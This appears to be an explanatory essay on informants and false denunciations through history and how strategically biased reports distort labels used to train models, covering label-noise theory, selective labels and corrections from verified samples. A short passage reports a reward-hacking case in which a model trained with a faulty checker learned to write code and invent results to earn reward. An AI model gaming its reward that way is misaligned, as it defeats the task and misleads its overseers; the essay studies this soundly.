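Informants can find out what the authorities want to hear. Leslie White, a prisoner in Los Angeles, showed on television how he collected details of a crime by posing as a police officer on the phone, then arranged to be moved close to the defendant. Sometimes the authorities supply the details themselves. Covey (2025), in *Manufacturing False Convictions*, found a strong link in the Registry's cases between jailhouse informants and misconduct by law enforcement. False testimony by informants also tended to occur in the same cases as false confessions by defendants.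 A jury might think each independently confirms the other, when both could have come from the same mistaken police theory.

Three such witnesses testified against Curtis Flowers, whom Mississippi tried six times for four murders committed in 1996. Two said at his first trial that he had confessed to them in jail. After a court overturned that conviction, both admitted they had lied. The third, Odell Hallmon, appeared for the defence at the second trial and said he had persuaded his sister to lie about Flowers for reward money. Hallmon then testified for the prosecution at all the later trials that Flowers had confessed to him, but eventually admitted he had made this up. All three said the prosecution had offered them incentives. The state dropped the charges in 2020.

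### Bounties after 2001

During the war in Afghanistan, the United States advertised rewards for the capture of al-Qaeda and Taliban members. One leaflet promised "wealth and power beyond your dreams" and millions of dollars, enough to support a whole village. Another offered about $4,285. In *Report on Guantanamo Detainees*, Denbeaux, Denbeaux and colleagues (2006) reproduced the leaflets and analysed the US government's evidence summaries for 517 men held at the American military prison in Guantanamo Bay, Cuba. Two of the researchers were lawyers for detainees.

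Their best-known figure is that Pakistan or the Northern Alliance, an Afghan force allied with the United States, captured 86% of the detainees and handed them over, but this counts only the men whose captor or place of capture appears in the summaries. That information is missing for 44% of all detainees. Of the whole group, the summaries attribute 36% to Pakistan and 11% to the Northern Alliance, for a total of 47%, and 5% to American forces. The true share from Pakistan and the Northern Alliance is probably well above 47%, because the US government would presumably have recorded its own captures. These figures don't show how many men were handed over for money.

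The evidence that bounties led to mistakes is clearest for the Uighurs, members of a mostly Muslim minority from China. At least two dozen were held at Guantanamo after fleeing to Afghanistan and Pakistan. Denbeaux and colleagues say there is no doubt that bounties were paid for some of them, and the US government later decided that many were not enemy combatants. But they fit the description on the leaflets, because they were foreign Muslims who had stayed in guest houses in Afghanistan and owned Kalashnikov rifles. The coercion model predicts this kind of error, in which the reporter delivers someone who matches the buyer's description.

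The wider group is harder to judge. Denbeaux and colleagues emphasise that the government's summaries contain no allegation of a hostile act by 55% of the detainees, and that the evidence against some included a Casio watch or olive-drab clothing. Brookings (2016) gives a more threatening picture. If all the allegations it counted are true, 169 detainees had military or terrorist training in Afghanistan and 84 fought for the Taliban. Both counts rely on the government's allegations, so neither shows whether the allegations are true. To measure the effect of the bounties, a researcher would need to compare the men handed over for money with similar men captured without a bounty.

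People can also inform for both money and a grudge. Afghan factions were already denouncing their rivals to the Americans for their own reasons, and a bounty would have paid them for it. Bergemann allows for such cases but expects a strong incentive to matter more than a grudge when people decide whom to report.

### The Stasi's regular informers

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, relied on "unofficial collaborators", citizens who secretly reported on the people around them. Bergemann writes in a note that recruited informers who meet regularly with the authorities largely fit the coercion model, but he did not test this on the Stasi or any similar network.

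The test would also be harder than in Soria. A villager chose whom to name to the inquisitors, while an officer can tell a recruited informer whom to watch. The choice of target is then better evidence about the officer than about the informer's motives. An informer with friends to protect could satisfy the officer with true but trivial reports. Counting false reports would then miss what the informer left out, which is the most important distortion.

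### What a model would learn from these reports

Bergemann concludes that authorities control a population most effectively when they let people denounce whomever they like. They also need fewer police when informers volunteer. By his figures, the Soviet Union, which relied on coercion, had one secret police officer for every 500 residents, about 20 times the Gestapo's ratio. He accepts that coercion was not the only reason for the difference. Even false denunciations help a dictatorship, because people who could be accused at any moment will try to look loyal. But he warns that controlling people this way is different from identifying offenders accurately, and reports used to train a model need to be accurate.

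Incentives can damage a model even if the number of false reports stays the same. Suppose groups A and B each have 5,000 people, 50 of them guilty. Reporters name 15 of the guilty people in each group, plus 100 innocent people across both groups. If the reporters are volunteers who accuse people they happen to dislike, and grudges are equally common in both groups, there will be 65 reports about each group. A model trained on these reports will often be wrong about individuals, but it will correctly learn that guilt is equally common in both groups.

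Now suppose the authority suspects group A and rewards people for reports. The reporters still name 30 guilty and 100 innocent people, but 80 of the innocent people are now in A. The model is trained on 95 reports about A and 35 about B, so it rates people in A as 2.7 times as likely to be guilty. The reports are still 23% accurate, but the authority is less likely to notice the errors because they now confirm what it already believed. Developers face a similar problem if annotators' pay depends on giving the expected answer.

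Volunteers can also produce a biased pattern, if one group attracts more hatred or has more quarrelsome neighbours. This bias comes from the relationships between reporters and the people they accuse, so a developer needs to know about those relationships. When reporters are paid or threatened, the developer needs to know what the receiver asked for and rewarded, because that is the source of the bias.

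A change in reporters' incentives can also look like a change in the behaviour they report. Someone who trained a model on the Soria complaints without knowing about the two edicts would conclude that secret Jewish practices had become much less common after 1500 and that offenders had moved closer to their accusers. Some of that may have been true. Keeping a record of what each reporter stood to gain or lose is the way to find out, because it lets researchers compare reports made under different conditions before combining them into one set of labels.

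## How did authorities check reports, and why did the checks often fail?

Authorities that relied on reports usually knew that many were false. They punished false accusers, looked for second witnesses, asked about quarrels and divorces, and sometimes let the accused appeal. These checks caught some liars, but they took time and staff that many authorities lacked, and several also silenced honest people.

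### Punishing false accusers

In classical Athens, ordinary citizens prosecuted offences against the public. To discourage them from using the courts against personal enemies, the law penalised any prosecutor who won less than a fifth of the jurors' votes. He had to pay 1,000 drachmas and lost at least part of his right to bring public charges. He faced the same penalties if he brought a charge and never took it to trial.

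Harris (1999), in *The Penalty for Frivolous Prosecutions in Athenian Law*, argues that such a prosecutor could never bring any public charge again. Wallace, in *Withdrawing Graphai in Ancient Athens*, reports that most scholars believe the prosecutor lost only the right to bring the same type of case. Historians also disagree about enforcement. M. H. Hansen counted at least 15 prosecutors who dropped a case without punishment, and only four who suffered for it. Harris replies that several of the 15 don't belong on the list, including one whose case went to trial.

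A prosecutor's share of the vote reflected his persuasiveness rather than his honesty, so a liar who convinced a quarter of the jurors paid nothing, while an honest man with weak evidence could lose a large sum. Someone else could also pay the fine. The politician Andocides claimed that a rival had paid a man 1,000 drachmas, the amount of the fine, to prosecute him. Some accusations carried no fine at all. The orator Isaeus, in *On The Estate Of Pyrrhus* (translated in 1927), told a court that people who made denunciations to the archon, one of the city's magistrates, ran no risk even if they won no votes. The Center for Hellenic Studies' *Discussion Series* describes Athens's measures against abusive lawsuits as moderate, with none an absolute obstacle to a creative litigant.

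Russia's Law Code of 1649, the *Sobornoe Ulozhenie*, set a harsher penalty. Anyone who deliberately made a false charge of treason was to receive the punishment the accused would have deserved, usually death. If slaves or peasants denounced their masters without evidence, officials had to disbelieve them, beat them with the knout, a heavy whip, and return them to their masters. But the code also prescribed death for anyone who knew of a plot against the tsar and failed to report it, so a peasant who was the only witness to a master's plotting risked punishment whether or not he reported it.

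Three of the 22 articles in the code's chapter on the tsar's safety deal with false denouncers, which Bergemann takes as a sign of how serious the problem had become. The denunciations he studied end in 1649, so we can't tell from them whether the code reduced lying.

Penalties like these work only if officials can distinguish a lie from a true accusation that nobody can prove. Suppose they punish half of all liars and, by mistake, a tenth of honest accusers. Liars run five times the risk, but because they may get rid of an enemy, honest witnesses who gain nothing from reporting may stop before they do.

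### Asking a second witness

During the Mau Mau uprising against British rule in Kenya in the 1950s, informers wearing hoods picked out suspected rebels for the security forces. Frank Kitson, a British officer whose account appears in *A Theory of Irregular War I*, disliked this system because the informers might use it to settle personal grudges. One safeguard was to use several informers, in the expectation that two or three of them would recognise any real rebel. Kitson found the process slow and hard on the informers, who grew hot and thirsty under their hoods.

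Requiring at least two informers to agree can improve accuracy if they act independently. Suppose each informer recognises 60% of real rebels and wrongly picks out 5% of innocent people. If the security forces use three informers and arrest anyone whom at least two pick out, they will catch about 65% of the rebels and only 0.7% of the innocent. But if the three come from the same family and share its feuds, they may all pick out the same innocent people, and 5% of the innocent will still be arrested. The security forces therefore need to know how the informers are connected, and hoods make those connections harder for anyone else to check.

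Officers in Kenya did not always check accusations carefully. The historian David Anderson, whom Kalyvas also cites, found that accusations by hooded informers and others needed no corroboration. The two accounts are compatible, since officers could use several informers at one screening without any rule requiring them to do so at the next.

Kalyvas found very few examples of effective cross-checking in civil wars, particularly in places that neither side fully controlled. Cross-checking requires an efficient bureaucracy, which armies at war can seldom spare. In 2003 the Colombian authorities arrested 74 people in the small town of Cartagena del Chairá on the word of one man, whom many residents accused of malice. An American officer in Iraq, faced with contradictory stories from informers and the people they had accused, admitted that he would never learn the truth.

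### Asking about motives

In 1941 Gestapo headquarters in Berlin told its offices that people were denouncing relatives, especially husbands and wives, for private purposes the regime had never intended. Under new rules, people who denounced a spouse had to say under oath whether they had started or were considering a divorce. The minister of justice added that a denouncer would not automatically win a divorce case even if the denunciation had exposed a serious crime.

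From the oath, the police could learn about one possible motive, but not whether the accusation was true. A wife who wants a divorce may also be the only person who has heard what her husband says at home. The minister's rule was a better safeguard in this respect, because it reduced what a spouse could gain from a denunciation without requiring anyone to guess at motives. Neither measure covered the neighbours and business rivals who made many of the other reports.

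### Naming the accuser

Spanish inquisitors protected their informants by keeping the charges vague. Defendants never learned exactly when or where they had allegedly offended, in case they worked out who had reported them. The vagueness also made it very hard to offer an alibi. In treason cases, the Russian code instead required officials to find an absent suspect and bring accuser and accused face to face.

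Making accusers appear in public can expose liars, but it also puts honest accusers at risk, because the accused person's friends will want revenge whether or not the report is true. Honest accusers may even be in more danger than liars, since someone who truthfully reports a killer can face retaliation from that killer, while a liar can choose a harmless victim. In Northern Ireland, one woman saw her husband's killers every day but said nothing because her relatives lived in the area.

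In a civil war, the family of a denounced person can take revenge by denouncing the accuser to the other side. Kalyvas therefore expects few denunciations where two armed groups have equal control, even if residents have plenty of information and grudges. American commanders faced a related problem in the Iraqi town of Tal Afar. They planned to show local sheikhs a list of 1,400 suspected insurgents and ask them to confirm or deny each name. They dropped the idea because few sheikhs would do either in front of other Iraqis.

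Anonymity is hard to guarantee in a small community. In one Greek village, a hooded man came with the Germans to identify resistance members, but so many people recognised him that he had to take off his hood.

### Outsiders and appeals

Some authorities tried to avoid local feuds by bringing in people from elsewhere. In 1864, during the American Civil War, a Union inspector general found that many soldiers in Missouri had suffered harm from rebels and wanted to punish personal enemies, so he recommended using troops from other states. An American adviser in Vietnam thought that the police chiefs in Phu Yen province had no vendettas there because they came from somewhere else.

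But outsiders know too little to recognise a malicious report. The Greek committee member could ignore a young man's accusations because he knew about the love affair behind them. Local knowledge can also help people deceive an army. In one Guatemalan town, the army's local agents ran a protection racket. They staged fake battles and painted guerrilla slogans on walls so that the army would think rebels had infiltrated the town, and residents who complained to the army could not convince it.

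Appeals can correct such mistakes if the person who hears them is independent and the accused is still alive. The Chinese Communists introduced appeals during their civil war, but the police were largely responsible for arrests, investigations and verdicts, and the party suspended appeals in times of crisis. Peru's special courts for terrorism convicted hundreds of people who later proved innocent. By the summer of 2000, pardons and reversed sentences had freed 1,089 prisoners, but many of them had already spent years in prison. Appeals could not help people who had been summarily executed.

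### Why receivers put up with false reports

The people who judged a report often had their own reasons to believe it. An acquittal dishonoured the inquisitors who had brought the case, which helps explain why they convicted almost everyone they tried. In Vietnam, quotas and rewards for "neutralising" enemy agents gave officials a reason not to check the names they received too carefully. Bergemann adds that a large number of denunciations can make a government look popular, even if most of the denouncers are concerned only with their neighbours.

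Wartime commanders also tended to think that missing an enemy was much worse than punishing an innocent person. Some Vietnamese insurgents had a slogan that it was better to kill by mistake than to release by mistake. American commanders in the Philippines around 1900 ordered the arrest of anyone they strongly suspected of helping the rebels, without waiting for evidence that would satisfy a court. If a commander considers missing one enemy as bad as punishing nine innocent people, punishing a suspect makes sense to him whenever the chance of guilt is above 1 in 10, so even a very unreliable report can lead to a death.

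Punishing the wrong people could still frighten others into obedience. British intelligence concluded in 1921 that only one of the people the Irish Republican Army had killed as informers had given the British information. It also concluded that the campaign against informers was highly effective.

Kalyvas explains this by what the public could see. People knew that the armed group had local agents, who helped it avoid the most obvious mistakes. Since real informers worked in secret, neighbours could rarely be sure that a victim was innocent. One Algerian recalled that when the independence movement killed someone, people were surprised to learn that the victim was a traitor, but assumed it must be true. Killings stop producing obedience if they look random, because obedience then offers no protection. Otherwise, an armed group can achieve its aim without finding out whether its reports are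 accurate.

### Filling the gaps with profiles

Forces that couldn't check a list of names often looked for outward signs of disloyalty among the people on it. Kalyvas calls this "secondary" profiling, because it starts only after someone supplies the names. Indian security forces in Punjab looked for Sikh men aged 18 to 40 with long beards and turbans. The Contras, who fought Nicaragua's Sandinista government, suspected rural teachers and health workers, and the Vietcong distrusted people who travelled to market towns where the government was present.

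A profile may contain some information about a person's loyalty, but none about what that person did. Relying on profiles also helps a malicious denouncer whose enemy happens to fit one. Greek rebels killed a village mayor, probably after a malicious denunciation by the brother of a woman he had falsely promised to marry. The mayor had often met the occupation authorities as part of his job, and Kalyvas thinks this may have tipped the decision against him.

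Profiling also skews the records towards people the authority already suspected, as rewards for informers can. If an army receives accusations against teachers and farmers but acts mainly on those against teachers, its files will list many teachers as confirmed enemies.

### Protecting informants by responding less

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) studies how an authority can try to stop misconduct when it can never verify a report. In its model, a monitor knows whether another person has misbehaved and can send the authority a message. That person doesn't see the message, but can credibly threaten to retaliate if the authority intervenes.

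Take a factory manager and an employee. Suppose inspectors visit half of the factories where an employee complains and no others. A visit then proves that the employee complained, so the manager can threaten to sack the employee if inspectors come. If the threat works, the employee stays silent, no inspectors come, and the manager never has to carry out the threat.

If the inspectors also visit a tenth of the factories where nobody has complained, the employee could lose the job even after keeping quiet, and so has less reason to stay silent. The manager must also sometimes carry out the threat against an employee who said nothing, and the factory then loses a worker.

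In symbols, let p₁ be the chance of an inspection after a complaint and p₀ the chance without one. Suppose an inspection is worth g to an employee who truthfully complained and nothing to one who kept quiet, and that retaliation costs the employee r. Complaining gives an expected p₁(g − r), and silence gives −p₀r. The employee complains if

r < g × p₁ / (p₁ − p₀)

With p₁ at 50% and p₀ at zero, any retaliation worse than g keeps the employee quiet. If p₀ is 10%, the retaliation has to be worse than 1.25g, and if p₀ is 25%, worse than 2g. If p₀ were also 50%, no threat would work, but the authority would be ignoring the complaints. The best policy therefore responds to complaints, but less sharply than it could. The drawback is that inspectors visit some factories without cause and don't investigate some true complaints.

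Iraqi soldiers used a version of this idea in a raid north of Baghdad. A woman whispered to them that her neighbour had grenades. They searched the neighbour's house and found nothing, then made a show of searching hers too, so that the neighbour wouldn't suspect her of informing.

The same reasoning helps with malicious reports. Suppose the authority doubles both rates, from 50% and 10% to 100% and 20%. The ratio in the formula stays at 1.25, so an employee whose manager behaves as before, whether the employee is honest or spiteful, has the same reasons to complain or keep quiet. But misconduct is now riskier for managers. If complaints fall from 200 to 150 per thousand factories, the drop must come from managers who changed their behaviour, because spite alone would have produced as many complaints as before.

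An authority can thus learn whether a policy is working without knowing how many complainants are malicious. But it still doesn't know which complaints are false, and a developer would need to know that to use each complaint as a label.

### When a second accuser makes the first less credible

Authorities can require several accusers to guard against one person's grudge. Pei and Strulovici show that this can backfire when each accuser knows about a different offence, as when two employees each say the same manager abused them.

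In the model, a potential offender has two opportunities to offend and weighs the benefit of each offence against the risk of punishment. Each opportunity has a different witness, who sees only that one. A witness may hold a private grudge or affinity, and suffers retaliation after making an accusation that fails to convict. The witnesses decide whether to accuse at the same time, without consulting each other. A judge who knows how everyone reasons then convicts if the probability of at least one offence exceeds a fixed standard of proof.

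With only one possible offence and one witness, severe punishment works well in this model. The judge rarely convicts on one person's word, so accusers risk retaliation, and only people with unusually strong grudges accuse anyone. Suppose grudges are normally distributed, and people make an accusation if their grudge is at least one standard deviation above average when they saw an offence, or two when they didn't. Then 15.9% of the first group and 2.3% of the second accuse someone, a ratio of 7. If the risk of retaliation raises both thresholds by two standard deviations, far fewer people accuse anyone, but the ratio rises to about 43. Some risk of retaliation therefore makes the remaining accusations more believable.

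With two witnesses and a severe punishment, the argument has three steps. The first is that the judge convicts only if both witnesses make an accusation. If one accusation were sometimes enough, two would make conviction certain, and every offence would add so much risk that nobody would offend. But a judge who knew that nobody offended would never convict, so one accusation can never be enough.

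Requiring two accusations then changes the offender's behaviour. Suppose each of two witnesses makes an accusation 50% of the time after seeing an offence and 10% of the time otherwise. The chance that both accuse the same person is 1% if neither has seen an offence, 5% if one has, and 25% if each has seen a separate offence. The second offence adds five times as much risk as the first, so a careful offender stops at one.

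The witnesses understand this too. Someone who saw an offence concludes that the other witness probably saw nothing, and has only a 10% chance of support. Someone who saw nothing thinks the other may have seen an offence. If the chance of that is one half, the chance of support is 30%. People who saw an offence therefore have more reason to fear retaliation than people who saw nothing, and the two groups' accusation rates move closer together. As the punishment grows, the ratio that measures informativeness falls towards 1. The judge then learns almost nothing from accusations, and can reach a 95% standard of proof only by being nearly that sure before hearing them. In the basic version of the model, where everyone would gain from offending, this means almost 95% of people offend.

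This result doesn't apply to the hooded men in Kenya, who were all asked whether the same suspect belonged to the same movement. It also doesn't apply to peer prediction, which pays people by comparing their reports on the same thing. When witnesses report on a single fact, one who knows it is true has good reason to expect the others to support it.

Pei and Strulovici's main remedy is to judge each charge separately and convict only if one specific offence is probable enough. The chance of conviction then rises by the same amount with each accusation, so an offender has no reason to stop at one, and a witness learns nothing about the other's experience. Accusations become informative again, and offences become rare. But this rule can be hard to defend in a particular case. Suppose there is a 99% chance that a manager abused exactly one of two employees, and each is equally likely to be the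 victim. Each charge is then 49.5% likely to be true. Under a 50% standard, the manager is acquitted, while someone facing a single charge that is 51% likely to be true is convicted.

An organisation that is unwilling to follow that rule can reduce the punishment instead. At certain moderate levels of punishment, one accusation is sometimes enough to convict, and a second accusation adds less to the risk of conviction than the first. People who offend then tend to do so repeatedly, which gives each victim reason to expect support from another. In the model, this results in fewer offenders, but each commits more offences.

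Keeping accusations secret until a second person comes forward is less promising. A lone accuser no longer has to fear retaliation, but people with a grudge can also make accusations at no risk. As a result, the receiver misses fewer offenders but punishes more innocent people.

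## Why does strategic misreporting harm a model more than random error?

A model can learn well from labels that are often wrong, as long as the errors affect everyone alike. But false reports made out of a grudge are concentrated on particular people, and nothing in the data distinguishes that pattern from a real difference in behaviour.

### How errors change the reported rate

Suppose reporters miss a share *a* of the true cases and wrongly report a share *b* of the false ones. If a share *p* of a group is guilty, the guilty members contribute (1 − *a*) × *p* to the reported rate and the innocent members contribute *b* × (1 − *p*). Adding the two and rearranging gives

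reported rate = *b* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × true rate

With *a* at 50% and *b* at 1%, groups in which 2%, 10% and 30% of people are guilty have reported rates of 1.98%, 5.9% and 15.7%, respectively. The reported rates are all wrong, but they are in the right order because the formula multiplies every true rate by the same positive number, here 0.49, and then adds 1%.

Yes-or-no decisions can stay accurate despite random error too. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues proved in *Learning with Noisy Labels* that if *a* and *b* are constant and add up to less than one, the best classifier for the noisy labels differs from the best one for correct labels only in its cut-off. With the rates above, a case that is 50% likely to be true has a 25.5% chance of being reported, so a developer who knows *a* and *b* should flag every case whose predicted chance of a report is above 25.5%. On one artificial dataset,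 their methods classified over 88% of cases correctly with 40% of the labels corrupted.

The factor 1 − *a* − *b* measures how informative the reports are. If it is zero, guilty and innocent people are equally likely to be reported, so the reported rate no longer depends on the true one. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) makes this point. If the factor is negative, innocent people are more likely to be reported than guilty ones, and the ranking reverses.

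*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) reports the same boundary in a language model trained to write Python code. An automatic checker rewarded programs that passed its tests, and the researchers randomly corrupted its verdicts. The model improved when the factor was above zero, though more slowly with more errors, and got worse when the factor was below zero. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports a similar experiment in which random errors at rates of up to 20% left average results within one percentage point of error-free training.

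Wrong rewards harm some models more than others. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards. In one, a model trained with wrong rewards on 40% of questions scored 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when trained without errors, but another model collapsed when only 30% were wrong.

Honest mistakes are not spread evenly either. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons, are noisy, and notes that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous questions. But Menon and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, errors leave the ranking intact if they are most common in borderline cases and become rarer as cases become clearer. Reports motivated by a grudge don't follow that pattern, because a spiteful neighbour may report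 someone whom any impartial observer would clear at once.

### When errors depend on who is accused

In a hypothetical example, two groups have the same number of offenders, and reporters name half the offenders in each. People in group B have hostile neighbours, so reporters name four times as many innocent people there as in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 10,000 |
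| Offenders | 200 | 200 |
| Reports about offenders | 100 | 100 |
| Reports about innocent people | 98 (1%) | 392 (4%) |
| All reports | 198 | 492 |

A model trained on these reports would rate people in B as about 2.5 times as risky as people in A. Removing the group label from the data may not help, because the model can often reconstruct it from a postcode or surname.

As with the rewarded informers, the damage comes from how the false reports are distributed, not from how many there are. If the same 490 were spread evenly, each group would be left with 345 reports.

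Hostility can also reverse the ranking. If group B had no offenders, its neighbours would still report 4% of 10,000 innocent people. That makes 400 reports, twice as many as group A gets with 200 real offenders. Small changes in *b* matter this much because there are so many innocent people. Reporting every offender in group A, instead of half of them, would add only 100 reports.

In both groups, *a* and *b* add up to only a little over one half. When errors vary from case to case, *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires this sum to be below one for every case, not just on average, and both groups meet that condition. This preserves the ranking among people who face the same error rates, but it doesn't guarantee a correct ranking between people whose neighbours treat them differently.

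Errors can even make the wrong label more likely than the right one. Suppose certain people each have a 30% chance of being guilty, and their neighbours report 90% of the guilty and 40% of the innocent. The reported rate is then 55%, so a model trained on these reports will label them all guilty. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) proved in *Label Noise* that no method can reliably avoid such mistakes if it learns only from the noisy labels and makes no further assumptions. With two possible labels and up to 10% of cases affected, the worst-case extra error is at least 5 percentage points, however much data the developer collects. They also found that training as if the labels were correct comes close to the best possible result, so a better algorithm is unlikely to solve the problem.

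### Errors that training can amplify

Training a language model with rewards creates a further danger, because the model produces the answers that a person or program judges. A judging error that is rare at first can become common once the model learns to trigger it.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker that had the right answers, and then added different kinds of error to the checker. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final result. Rejecting correct answers written in a particular format had a similar effect, because the model learned to avoid that format.

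Rewarding wrong answers that contained a particular word did much more harm. With the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64%, compared with 86% for error-free training, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary. With the word "python", accuracy fell below 1% because the model had started to write code and make up the result, which earned the reward without a correct sum. Egashira and colleagues found that such a collapse can happen even if the checker wrongly accepts very few answers at the start, so a developer who measured the checker's error rate before training could easily miss the danger.

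Consistent errors don't always cause this much damage. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small model on programming tasks whose tests accepted the same wrong programs every time. The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on new tasks the model scored only 0.2 points lower than one trained with stricter tests. The model already tended to write these wrong programs before training, and their share did not grow over the 400 training steps. A longer run or a larger model might give a different result.

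These experiments used automatic checkers because the researchers had to know the right answers to count the errors. Human raters who consistently reward one kind of answer would create the same sort of pattern, which is one reason even a small number of poisoned ratings could matter.

### More reports, more confidence in the wrong answer

Collecting more data reduces random error but doesn't correct the bias from strategic misreporting. With 10,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the reported rates is about 2.1 to 2.9. With a million in each, it narrows to 2.44 to 2.53. The true ratio is 1, so the larger dataset gives stronger evidence for a wrong conclusion.

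*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) documents this problem in surveys of COVID-19 vaccination. By May 2021, a survey of about 250,000 Facebook users a week overestimated the share of US adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points, and a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round overestimated it by 14. A carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people was only 4 points off, and its margin of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

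Bradley and colleagues break the error into three parts:

error = correlation × √((*N* − *n*) / *n*) × standard deviation

Here *N* is the population, *n* is the number of people who respond, and the correlation is between responding and having been vaccinated. If 250,000 out of 250 million adults respond, the square root is about 32. With half the population vaccinated, the standard deviation is 0.5, so a correlation of just 0.01 produces an error of 16 percentage points. A random sample of ten people would typically have an error of about the same size. The surveys' errors seem to have come mainly from who responded rather than from dishonest answers, but a larger sample wouldn't cancel out dishonest answers that consistently lean one way either.

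### Why a test on reported data misses the fault

Developers usually hold back some of their data to test the model. If they hold back a fifth of the records in the two-group example, the test data will contain about 40 reports on 2,000 people in group A and 98 on 2,000 people in group B. The model's predictions of 1.98% and 4.92% will look very accurate. A model that correctly gave both groups a risk of 2% would seem to underestimate group B's risk by more than half, and the developers would probably reject it.

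Courts in the United States use tools with this weakness to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Developers train and test the tools on rearrests, but many offences never lead to an arrest. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) reanalysed data on one such tool, COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica had found that COMPAS wrongly classed black defendants as high-risk more often than it did white defendants. Fogliato and colleagues asked what would follow if the two groups reoffended at the same rate and the police had missed more of the white offenders. Under most assumptions about who the missed offenders were, the gaps between the groups were larger than those measured from rearrests. They did not show that the true rates were equal, but rearrest data alone could not rule out that possibility.

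A developer who tries to make a model fair by using the same faulty labels can make the model worse. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) gives an example in which one group's labels are all correct and a quarter of the other group's are wrong. The developer requires the model to detect the same share of positive cases in both groups. It detects 50% in each according to the recorded labels, but according to the true labels it detects 50% in the first group and 67% in the second. Without the requirement, a model could have detected 100% in the first group and still 67% in the second.

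### Cases that nobody checks

A receiver that trains only on cases someone has checked, as platforms do with reviewed posts, has no labels for the unchecked cases. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from child welfare, policing, lending, hiring and content moderation.

Selective labels can mislead a model even when every label is correct. For example, a town might have 1,000 noisy households, 40 of which neglect a child, and 1,000 quiet ones, 20 of which do. Neighbours readily complain about the noisy households, so investigators visit 300 of them and find neglect in 30. Neighbours complain about a quiet household only if they have seen something serious, so investigators visit 20 and find neglect in 10. A model trained on these visits would estimate the risk at 10% for noisy households and 50% for quiet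 ones, although noisy households are twice as likely to neglect a child.

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found a similar reversal in medicine. They trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, using patients whom doctors had selected for an invasive heart test. The models predicted which of these patients would receive a stent or bypass. When comparing a patient who did with one who didn't, they scored the first higher 74 to 77% of the time. Among untested patients, the models scored those who soon had a serious cardiac event above those who didn't only 38 to 48% of the time, which is worse than chance.

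Their explanation is that doctors tend to test a patient with a normal-looking ECG only if something else, such as the symptoms, worries them. Many of these patients turn out to be ill, so the models learn to associate a normal-looking ECG with danger. Part of the drop could come from the change of outcome, since nobody knows which untested patients would have needed a procedure. But models trained on forms of the disease that show up clearly on an ECG still reached 68 to 71%, while one trained on unstable angina, which may not show up on one, reached only 31%.

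Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of people it underrepresents. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that this often fails with selective labels, which exist only for the cases someone chose to check, even if the data include everything that influenced that choice. If investigators never visit a certain kind of household, the data contain no such households to give more weight to. The gap will also persist if the receiver uses old cases to decide where to look next, as when police repeatedly patrol the same areas.

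### What a verified sample can repair

The most direct remedy is to pick some people at random, whether or not anyone has reported them, and find out the truth about each one independently. The receiver can then estimate *a* and *b* and run the formula backwards:

true rate = (reported rate − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to work by Rogan and Gladen in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also applies it to the verdicts of AI systems that grade other systems' answers.

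In the two-group example, the correction gives 2% for both groups only if the receiver estimates each group's error rates separately. The combined *b* for the two groups is 2.5%. Using that figure for both would give estimated true rates of −1.1% for group A and 5.1% for group B, which is worse than no correction.

Small samples can also produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a film dataset with only three verified examples of one of the two labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction is also unstable if 1 − *a* − *b* is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error in the estimates.

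Another method avoids estimating *a* and *b*. The receiver starts with the reported rate for the whole group and adds the average difference between truth and report in the verified sample. Suppose the receiver verifies a random sample of 1,000 people from group B and finds that 49 were reported and 20 are guilty. Adding the difference of −2.9 percentage points lowers the estimate from the reported rate of 4.92% to about 2%. This is a simple form of prediction-powered inference. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version in which the receiver chooses how much weight to give the cheap labels (here, the reports), and the estimate is unbiased even if those labels are biased.

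Dishonest reporters cannot bias this method's estimate as long as they have no influence over who is in the sample. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) explains that such corrections need no assumptions about errors in the cheap labels if the receiver knows each case's chance of being sampled. *“You” Is Not Toxic* (2026) considers a labeller that knows the true answers and tries to mislead. This labeller can force the receiver to buy more verified labels, but the estimate stays unbiased.

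Lies make the reports less useful. If the two groups were very large, group A's reports could reduce the number of verified cases needed for a given precision by about 24%, but group B's could reduce it by only about 9%. A receiver estimating the true rate in group B could therefore almost ignore the reports and rely on the verified sample.

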